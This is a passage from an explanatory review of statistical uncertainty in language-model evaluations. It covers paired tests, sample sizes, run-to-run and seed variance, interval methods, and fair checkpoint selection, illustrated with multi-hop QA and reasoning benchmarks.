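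SFT on arithmetic problems raised the smaller model's F1 on HotpotQA by 4.3 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.7. If the scores came from separate questions, the intervals for these changes would be −1 to 10 points and −7 to 4 points. Both include zero, so the results don't show whether SFT helped. RL scored 7.9 and 9.0 points higher than SFT, and these differences are better supported, with intervals of 2 to 13 and 3 to 15 points. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

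### Comparing models on the same questions

Before running a test, researchers can calculate its power, which is the chance that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. A common target is 80%. For a significant result, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short by chance. To raise the success rate to 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. This gives

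questions needed = 2.80² × (variance of the difference on one question) / (true difference)²

If two models have true accuracies of 40% and 44% and answer separate questions, the variance is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.486, and each model must be tested on about 2,400 questions to detect the difference.

If both models answer the same questions, researchers can make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. Suppose the results are as follows.

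| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 32% | 8% |
| Model A wrong | 12% | 48% |

The models disagree on 20% of the questions. The difference between their scores is +1 on 12% of questions, −1 on 8% and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.04. Its variance is 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.198, so the paired test needs only about 970 questions. Pairing helps because a question that is easy or hard for both models no longer adds to the error.

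The advantage of pairing depends on how often the models agree. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of questions and pairing would give no advantage. Models usually agree more than that, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that models with similar overall accuracy tend to get the same questions right. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, LLaMA3.1-8B with and without exemplars disagreed on only 14% of questions. A starting model that rarely uses the answer tags will disagree with its fine-tuned version far more often, but the difference in score is then usually large.

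The next table applies these formulas to common test sizes, assuming that one model scores 40%. The last two columns give the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. *ARBOR* (2026) uses the 200-question samples, drawing one from each of HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue to test search agents.

| Questions | Example | 95% interval for one score | Detectable difference, separate questions | Detectable difference, same questions, 20% disagreement |
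|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Bamboogle | ±8.6 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| 200 | small samples | ±6.8 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| 500 | common samples | ±4.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| 2,417 | MuSiQue development set | ±2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 7,405 | HotpotQA development set | ±1.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 12,576 | 2Wiki development set | ±0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A test set can detect even smaller differences between two models when their answers agree more often. This is how Chen, Zhang and colleagues could find a significant half-point gain on a test set of 3,500 HotpotQA questions after training on legal contracts.

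A paired analysis could change whether Kabra and colleagues' SFT result is statistically significant. If the two models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from about 2.8 points to 2.0, and the smaller model's 4.3-point gain would just be significant. With a correlation of 0.3, it would not. The correlation can be calculated from the saved scores for each question, but not from the two average scores. Miller recommends that papers report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation when comparing two models.

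Miller also recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. In a supporting example, he calculates that a paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference when the scores have a correlation of 0.5. The correct number is about 730, because the calculation reduces the variance by a third when that correlation should halve it. The recommendation is still sensible, since the example also assumes no randomness in the model's answers.

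### Why an effect of the prompt takes more questions

The interaction between training and prompt is calculated from four scores, each with its own chance error. If the starting and fine-tuned models disagree on 20% of questions under each prompt, each gain has a variance of about 0.2/n. If the changes under the two prompts are unrelated, the interaction has a variance of about 0.4/n. Detecting a 4-point interaction then takes nearly 2,000 questions, twice as many as detecting a 4-point gain.

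In practice the disadvantage is often greater, because an interaction can be smaller than the gain it modifies. Suppose fine-tuning adds 8 points zero-shot and an in-context example halves that gain. Detecting the 8-point gain takes about 240 questions, but detecting the 4-point interaction takes eight times as many.

A test with 500 questions would easily detect the interaction of −21 points in the earlier invented example. Under the same assumptions, it would miss a smaller interaction about half the time, such as the 5.6 points by which one exemplar reduced the gain on HellaSwag in *GPT-Fathom*. This calculation slightly understates the test's sensitivity if fine-tuning tends to correct the same questions under both prompts, because some of the noise then cancels. A researcher can check this by calculating the interaction separately for each question.

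### Missed differences and exaggerated ones

A result that isn't significant often means only that the test was too small. Suppose fine-tuning really adds 4 points on Bamboogle, and the two models disagree on 20% of questions. The standard error of the paired difference is 4.0 points, so a measured gain has to exceed 7.8 points to be significant, which would happen in only about 17% of experiments. In the other 83%, the researchers might report "no significant difference", and a reader could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning didn't help.

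Reporting the interval prevents this mistake. If the measured gain is 3 points with an interval of −5 to 11, a useful improvement is still possible. An interval of −0.8 to 1.2 around a gain of 0.2 points rules one out.

The 17% of experiments that do find a significant gain overestimate it. The true gain is 4 points, but each of these experiments measured at least 7.8, and on average they measured about 10. If journals and researchers favour significant results, published gains from small tests will therefore be too large, even if every team reports its numbers honestly. With 970 questions, the significant results would average about 4.5 points.

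Chance may explain some reported gains in mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested several models made by applying RL to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. The developers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on tests that included AIME'24, which has 30 questions. In the new tests, averaged over ten runs, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for R1-Distill-1.5B, and none of the improvements was significant.

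Chance may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two teams may also have used different prompts, settings or hardware. Some gains from RL remain on re-testing. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill, improved significantly, and RL raised the score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, a test with 500 questions.

### Noise from questions and noise from answers

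The standard error combines two kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another sample might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from the model's answers. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

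Let x be a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. This chance varies from question to question. If the model answers each of n questions k times and the score is the average, then

variance of the score = (variance of x + average of x(1 − x) / k) / n

Only the second term contains k, so repeated answers reduce only the noise from answers. Additional questions reduce both.

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. The table gives the resulting standard errors in points.

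| Answers per question | 125 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| unlimited | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Answering 500 questions once gives a more precise score than answering 125 questions any number of times. Repeating questions still helps when no more exist, as with Bamboogle. In another of Miller's examples, a paired comparison on 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

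Real models may benefit less from repeated runs than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 42% in Miller's evenly spread example. The models ran at a low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and a higher one would probably make repetition more useful.

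Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting repeated answers as separate questions. With five answers to each of 99 problems, treating the 495 results as independent questions produced intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

To claim that one model beats another on these 125 questions, a researcher only needs to account for noise in the models' answers. A claim about multi-hop reasoning in general also covers questions outside the test set, so the researcher needs to account for noise from the choice of questions too.

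Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise from answers. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a set of yes/no questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance of x triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise is the same as for a single random answer, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. The average score may also change, and the model is then tested at a setting that its users might not choose.

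### How much scores vary in practice

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise from answers directly by running each model several times on the same questions. The table shows their results for R1-Distill-1.5B, with ten runs on each of the first two tests and three on the last. The final column is calculated from the formulas above by subtracting the measured variance between runs from the total variance, p(1 − p)/n.

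| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 71.5% | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The standard deviation between runs is the typical distance of one run from the average. On AIME'24, a single run could easily be 5 points too high or too low. The standard deviation of 0.3 on MATH500 measures only how much the score varies when the same model answers the same 500 questions again. The uncertainty about the model's mathematical ability is about five times as large.

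They also found that scores on AIME'24 changed by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computer clusters, even after averaging over several runs. A starting model and its fine-tuned version should therefore run on the same hardware and software. For small tests, they recommend running each model at least ten times and reporting the standard deviation.

Two other sources give similar figures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists results from three runs of each of 14 models during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The average standard deviation was 1.5 points on GPQA. It was only 0.5 points on AIME'24, because each score was an average over 32 answers per question. This is close to the formula's prediction of 0.8, which is Hochlehnert and colleagues' 4.8 points divided by √32.

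*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged AI system on the same 20 games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0. A researcher who got the lowest score first and the highest second could have mistaken the 12-point difference for an improvement.

The most relevant measurements for multi-hop questions come from *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025). They ran each setup 30 times on six tasks, including 100 questions from HotpotQA. Using GPT-4.1 Nano, they compared ten strategies, such as asking the model for a chain of thought or having it alternate between reasoning and searching. The best strategy on HotpotQA beat the runner-up in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a researcher who ran each of the two once would have failed to identify the better one almost a quarter of the time.

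Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, in several cases at least as much as at 0.7. Potatmitis and colleagues suspect causes such as how hosting companies batch requests, but they did not test this. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average scores without making them more consistent. Fixing the answer format can therefore remove a bias from a transfer gain without making the gain less noisy.

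In that study, the median 95% interval was about 5 points wide after three runs and less than 2 points wide after 30. These intervals measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. With 100 HotpotQA questions, the choice of questions could still shift a score by several points.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that larger tests reduce this second error for models with 7 billion parameters. The average 95% interval was ±8.3 points on COPA (100 questions), ±4.0 points on HumanEval (164 questions) and ±0.9 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions). Copies of the model that differed only in their training seed had scores that varied less than this on most tests, probably in part because they all answered the same questions.

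Madaan and colleagues also tried replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the ratio of the average score to the standard deviation between seeds from 46 to 382, which makes small improvements easier to see during training. Probabilities are harder to use on multi-hop tests with a chain of thought, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

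### Questions that resemble each other

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage or a template, a model that gets one right will probably get the others right, so each extra question adds less information.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much test scores vary when school mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates, with 10 problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval didn't widen to account for the shared templates, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

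Survey statisticians estimate the effect by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions from each template and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same one. With Qiu's values of 10 and 0.74, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so 100 questions are worth about 13 independent ones.

2Wiki also uses templates, and MuSiQue uses some of its single-hop questions in more than one chain. The correlation is probably lower than in Qiu's data, because a model may know the director of one film but not of another, but even a low correlation can matter. If 500 questions came from 50 templates and ρ were 0.1, the standard error at 40% accuracy would be 3.0 points instead of 2.2. Researchers would need to account for this if they wanted to draw conclusions about multi-hop questions in general, rather than only about 2Wiki's own templates.

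Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between related questions to the ordinary variance. For Anthropic models on DROP, whose 9,622 questions come from only 588 passages, clustering increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The method works poorly with very few groups because the test contains little information about how much the groups differ. In that case, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results.

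### Which error bars to use

Miller recommends reporting every score with its standard error and the number of questions. Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agree that papers should include error bars but object to using these formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

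Their simplest example is a model that gets every question wrong. Its estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, which implies complete certainty after only three questions. They also simulated many tests with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, had the same problem.

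One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p and z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The formula moves the centre of the interval slightly towards 50% and never gives a limit below 0% or above 100%. For a model that gets 50 of Bamboogle's 125 questions right, it gives 31.8% to 48.8%, almost the same as the normal interval of 31.4% to 48.6%. For a model that gets only two right, it gives 0.4% to 5.6%, while the normal interval is −0.6% to 3.8%. The objection therefore makes little difference to most of the Bamboogle comparisons above, but it matters for very weak starting models, such as one that rarely puts its answer in the right tags.

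Their other alternative is Bayesian. It first assumes that every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates this with the results. After c correct and w wrong answers, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution. To compare two models, a researcher draws a few thousand values from each model's distribution and counts how often the first is higher. If ReARTeR's 43.8% on Bamboogle means 55 correct answers out of 125, there is about an 84% chance that Song and colleagues' trained model is better. This is more informative than "not significant", but it falls well short of proof.

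Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired version, which accounts for the models tending to get the same questions right or wrong. In their simulations of small paired tests, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should.

A standard criticism of Bayesian methods is that the starting assumption can influence the result. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulating models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, while assuming that all accuracies were equally likely. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal intervals and often did better. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are adequate for large tests. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no less accurate on large tests, so researchers can use them without deciding how many questions a normal interval needs.

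They also argue that the central limit theorem doesn't apply directly to F1, but in their example F1 is calculated once, from the total counts of correct and incorrect classifications. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each question has its own F1 and the reported score is the average, so Miller's formula works as long as the test is large enough.

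## How much do results vary between training runs and checkpoints?

Running the same fine-tuning twice gives two different models because parts of training are random, including the order of the training questions and, in RL, the model's own attempts at them. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In most recent studies, scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of less than 2 points, but in one study it was 4.4. Scores sometimes vary far more on OOD tests than on familiar data, and checkpoints from a single run can also have very different scores.

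### Why a larger test set doesn't help

Suppose researchers train one model with method A and one with method B, and A's model scores 4 points higher. With enough test questions, they can be almost certain that A's model is better than B's. But they usually want to claim that method A is better, and a second run of each method might reverse the order. However many questions the models answer, the researchers have only one run per method to support that claim.

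If they train several models with the same method and test them all on the same questions, then approximately

variance of the method's mean score = (variance between runs) / (number of seeds) + (variance from the choice of questions)

The question term, which is the squared standard error from the last section, shrinks as the test grows, but the run term shrinks only with more runs. The table below gives the standard error of the mean score, in points, for an invented example in which runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and the average accuracy is 40%.

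| Test questions | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 12,576 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Five runs tested on 500 questions give a more precise result than one run tested on 12,500. Testing both methods on the same questions reduces only the error from sampling questions, not the variation between runs. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between the methods has a standard error of at least 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, so its 95% interval extends more than 8 points either way even with unlimited questions.

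In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured fairness between accents as the highest error rate of any group divided by the lowest. When they enlarged the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for a single run's ratio became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between runs fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

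### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI questions.

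McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which has questions of the same kind but is designed to detect models that rely only on which words two sentences share. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would score 50%. All the models did well on questions where relying on shared words gives the right answer.

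McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good end points, so small random differences determine which one a model reaches. A model can apparently do well on MNLI whether or not it relies much on word order. Something similar could happen with HotpotQA, since a model can answer many of its questions either by combining facts or by taking a shortcut. Two runs might then score the same on HotpotQA but quite differently on MuSiQue, where fewer shortcuts work.

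Dutt and colleagues found much less variation. They trained each setup with three seeds, and the standard deviations of F1 were between 0 and 3.2 points on their question-answering datasets, which included MuSiQue questions and the version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs. On HANS as a whole, the standard deviation was only 1.2 points for fully fine-tuned BERT-base but reached 6.8 for one version of another model, OPT.

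They present this as a disagreement with the earlier study, but the two results may be compatible. In the 100 BERT runs, nearly all the variation was in one of HANS's six categories, where scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the categories are equal in size, that adds only about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. A dataset average can therefore look stable while the runs differ greatly on the questions that matter most. Researchers could check for this on MuSiQue by reporting the spread between seeds separately for two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions.

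### How much current models vary

The largest recent figure is a gap of 7.7 points between runs of the same setup, reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026). Kirouane and Petrocheilos used SFT to teach models with 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, so they spent several weeks building new training datasets, and only then repeated one setup with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

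The answer format may partly explain the low score. That model left out the requested final answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its accuracy on logic questions was also about 20 points lower. Some effects of the training were very stable, however. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek.

To work out how many seeds they would need, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a formula like the one for test questions. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference,

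seeds per method ≈ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation between runs / true difference)²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, this gives about 11 seeds per method for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for a difference of 3.2. They could not run that many seeds in either case. This standard deviation is also very uncertain because it comes from three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be from about 2.3 to 28 points.

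Other recent studies report smaller spreads. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary SFT with a more elaborate method on general-knowledge questions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers RL on programming problems, and *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) covers RL on questions about images. *LODESTAR* (2026) is the closest to multi-hop research because it uses RL to improve question answering with retrieved text, but it doesn't train the model that answers the questions.

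| Study | Training | Test | Seeds | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | ordinary SFT | TriviaQA | 3 | 0.1 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* | the more elaborate method | TriviaQA | 4 | 1.6 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | RL, 7 billion parameters | programming | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
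| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | RL, 32 billion parameters | programming | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *LODESTAR* | RL | average of five datasets | 3 | 0.5 |
| *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* | RL (GRPO) | source dataset | 2 | about 1.1 |
| *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* | RL (GRPO) | average of OOD tests | 2 | about 0.1 |

The two methods tested on TriviaQA have very different spreads, so researchers can't assume that the variation measured for one method applies to another. Some of the small figures are averages over several datasets, and averaging cancels out part of the noise. Two or three runs can also easily miss an occasional bad one.

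In the image study, scores varied less on OOD tests than on the source dataset, whereas BERT's varied more. Ginjala and colleagues found an extreme case of the BERT pattern. Their six runs had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like the training data but differed by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another source. The run with the lowest error rate on the first set of recordings had the highest on the second.

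### Real differences and lucky scores

Two models can also get different scores without differing in quality, simply because each happens to get different questions right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives a way to remove this effect. For a test with n questions,

real variance between runs = n/(n − 1) × (variance of the test score − V/n²)

V is the sum of each question's variance between runs, with a wrong answer scored as 1 and a right answer as 0. If each run's mistakes were independent of one another, the variance of the test score would be V/n².

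Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the real standard deviation was only 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation was real. For image classifiers, the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches, which were unlike the training images.

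The correction matters most for small tests. The variances over five seeds in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) correspond to standard deviations of 3.6 points on COPA and 0.3 on QQP, a much larger dataset. COPA's test has only 100 questions, so some of its spread probably comes from chance on individual questions.

When a model's answers are partly random, differences between repeated tests of the same model can be mistaken for variation between training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares sets of problems selected by how often an RL-trained model solved them in 32 attempts. Testing the same model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement between the sets as testing models trained with different seeds.

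Real variation between training runs could weaken some of the multi-hop evidence, such as RL's lead over SFT on HotpotQA in the experiments by Kabra and colleagues. The intervals for that lead account only for the choice of test questions. If each method's scores had a real standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the intervals would widen to about 0 to 16 points for the smaller model and 1 to 17 for the larger one. RL would probably still be better, especially since it scored higher with both models, but the size of its advantage would be very uncertain.

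### When the best checkpoint comes early

A method's score also depends on when training stops. Chu and colleagues found that RL generalises better than SFT in a card game. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* uses the same game and tests the models at many checkpoints instead of only at the end. OOD accuracy, measured with the face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for a Llama model and at checkpoint 120 of 800 for a Qwen model, then slowly fell.

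Ordinary monitoring wouldn't have revealed this. Researchers usually watch the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability. On problems with the training rules, the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising after the OOD peak. Even the loss on OOD problems was misleading, because it began to rise around checkpoint 50 while OOD accuracy was still improving. The researchers think the model misread the face cards more and more, which raised the loss a lot, but did the arithmetic better whenever it read them correctly.

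RL after the last SFT checkpoint recovered much of the lost OOD accuracy, but never beat the best SFT checkpoint. RL's advantage in the original experiment may therefore have come partly from comparing it with SFT that had gone on too long. However, this comparison favors SFT, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint using the OOD scores. The test had only 234 problems, so the variation in the Llama model's scores between 13% and 17% from checkpoint 60 to 130 could easily be chance. The long decline afterwards is better evidence than the exact position of the peak.

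The peak can also come late. On a matrix task, the Qwen model's OOD score was highest at checkpoint 650, shortly before RL began at checkpoint 800. Ren and colleagues found a dip followed by a recovery, so no single stopping point suits every experiment.

### The same fine-tuning from different starting points

The checkpoint at which fine-tuning begins can also matter. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from the original training of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got 81% of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were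 stable throughout.

A multi-hop test gave similar results. The prompt listed about 100 facts about a historical figure but not the name, and the model had to identify the person and then answer a further question, such as who their doctor was. For one figure, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five questions per figure, so a change on one or two of them would change the score a lot.

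Wen and colleagues then picked two OLMo checkpoints, one that had done consistently well on these small tests and one that had done badly, and fine-tuned both on the same mathematics data. The first, taken after 4.5 trillion tokens of training, scored 36.3% on the science test GPQA. The second, taken after 4.9 trillion, scored only 29.8%. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so part of the gap could be chance. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings on one of the small tests but didn't eliminate them.

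More seeds wouldn't reveal this kind of variation, because every run would start from the same model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MuSiQue ten times shows how well the method works on that model. Using some of those runs for other starting models would better support a broader claim.

### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on the target dataset uses that dataset's answers, so the dataset is no longer unseen. It also inflates the score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

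Reporting the best checkpoint's score helps a method more when it has more saved checkpoints. Suppose one method has 5 checkpoints and another has 20, all with the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the best of 5 will score about 1.7 points too high and the best of 20 about 2.8 points too high, so the method with 20 checkpoints will appear to lead by about a point. Real checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the effect smaller.

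Choosing the best seed causes the same problem. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and split the test set in two. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | Does it use the target dataset? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint after a fixed amount of training | no | the amount may suit one method better |
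| Best score or lowest loss on unused source questions | no | can miss the best checkpoint for OOD questions |
| Best score on a third dataset | no | the third dataset may favour different checkpoints from the target |
| Best score on half of the target, reported on the other half | yes | the target is no longer unseen, and fewer questions remain for the test |
| Best score on the whole target | yes | inflates the score and favours the method with more checkpoints |

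*LODESTAR* always uses the checkpoint from the last of 300 training steps. For its more detailed tests, it uses the median of its three runs rather than the best.

Selecting a checkpoint by its score on a third dataset is reasonable when the best stopping point is unknown, and Fu and colleagues also selected checkpoints on held-out datasets. This works only if the same checkpoints do well on both the third dataset and the test dataset, which is far from certain. When Wen and colleagues tested OLMo checkpoints on two sets of film reviews with deliberately reversed labels, the correlation between the scores was only 0.43. The third dataset also needs enough questions. In the ten original training runs that Madaan and colleagues compared, scores rose almost steadily across checkpoints on the large HellaSwag test but often fell on the much smaller COPA test.

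For most transfer tests, the last checkpoint is probably the best default, provided that researchers fix the amount of training in advance and give each method a fair chance to finish learning. They can also plot both methods' scores on the target dataset at every checkpoint, without using the plot to pick a winner. If one method leads almost throughout, the choice of checkpoint hardly matters, but if the curves cross, which method transfers better depends on when training stops.
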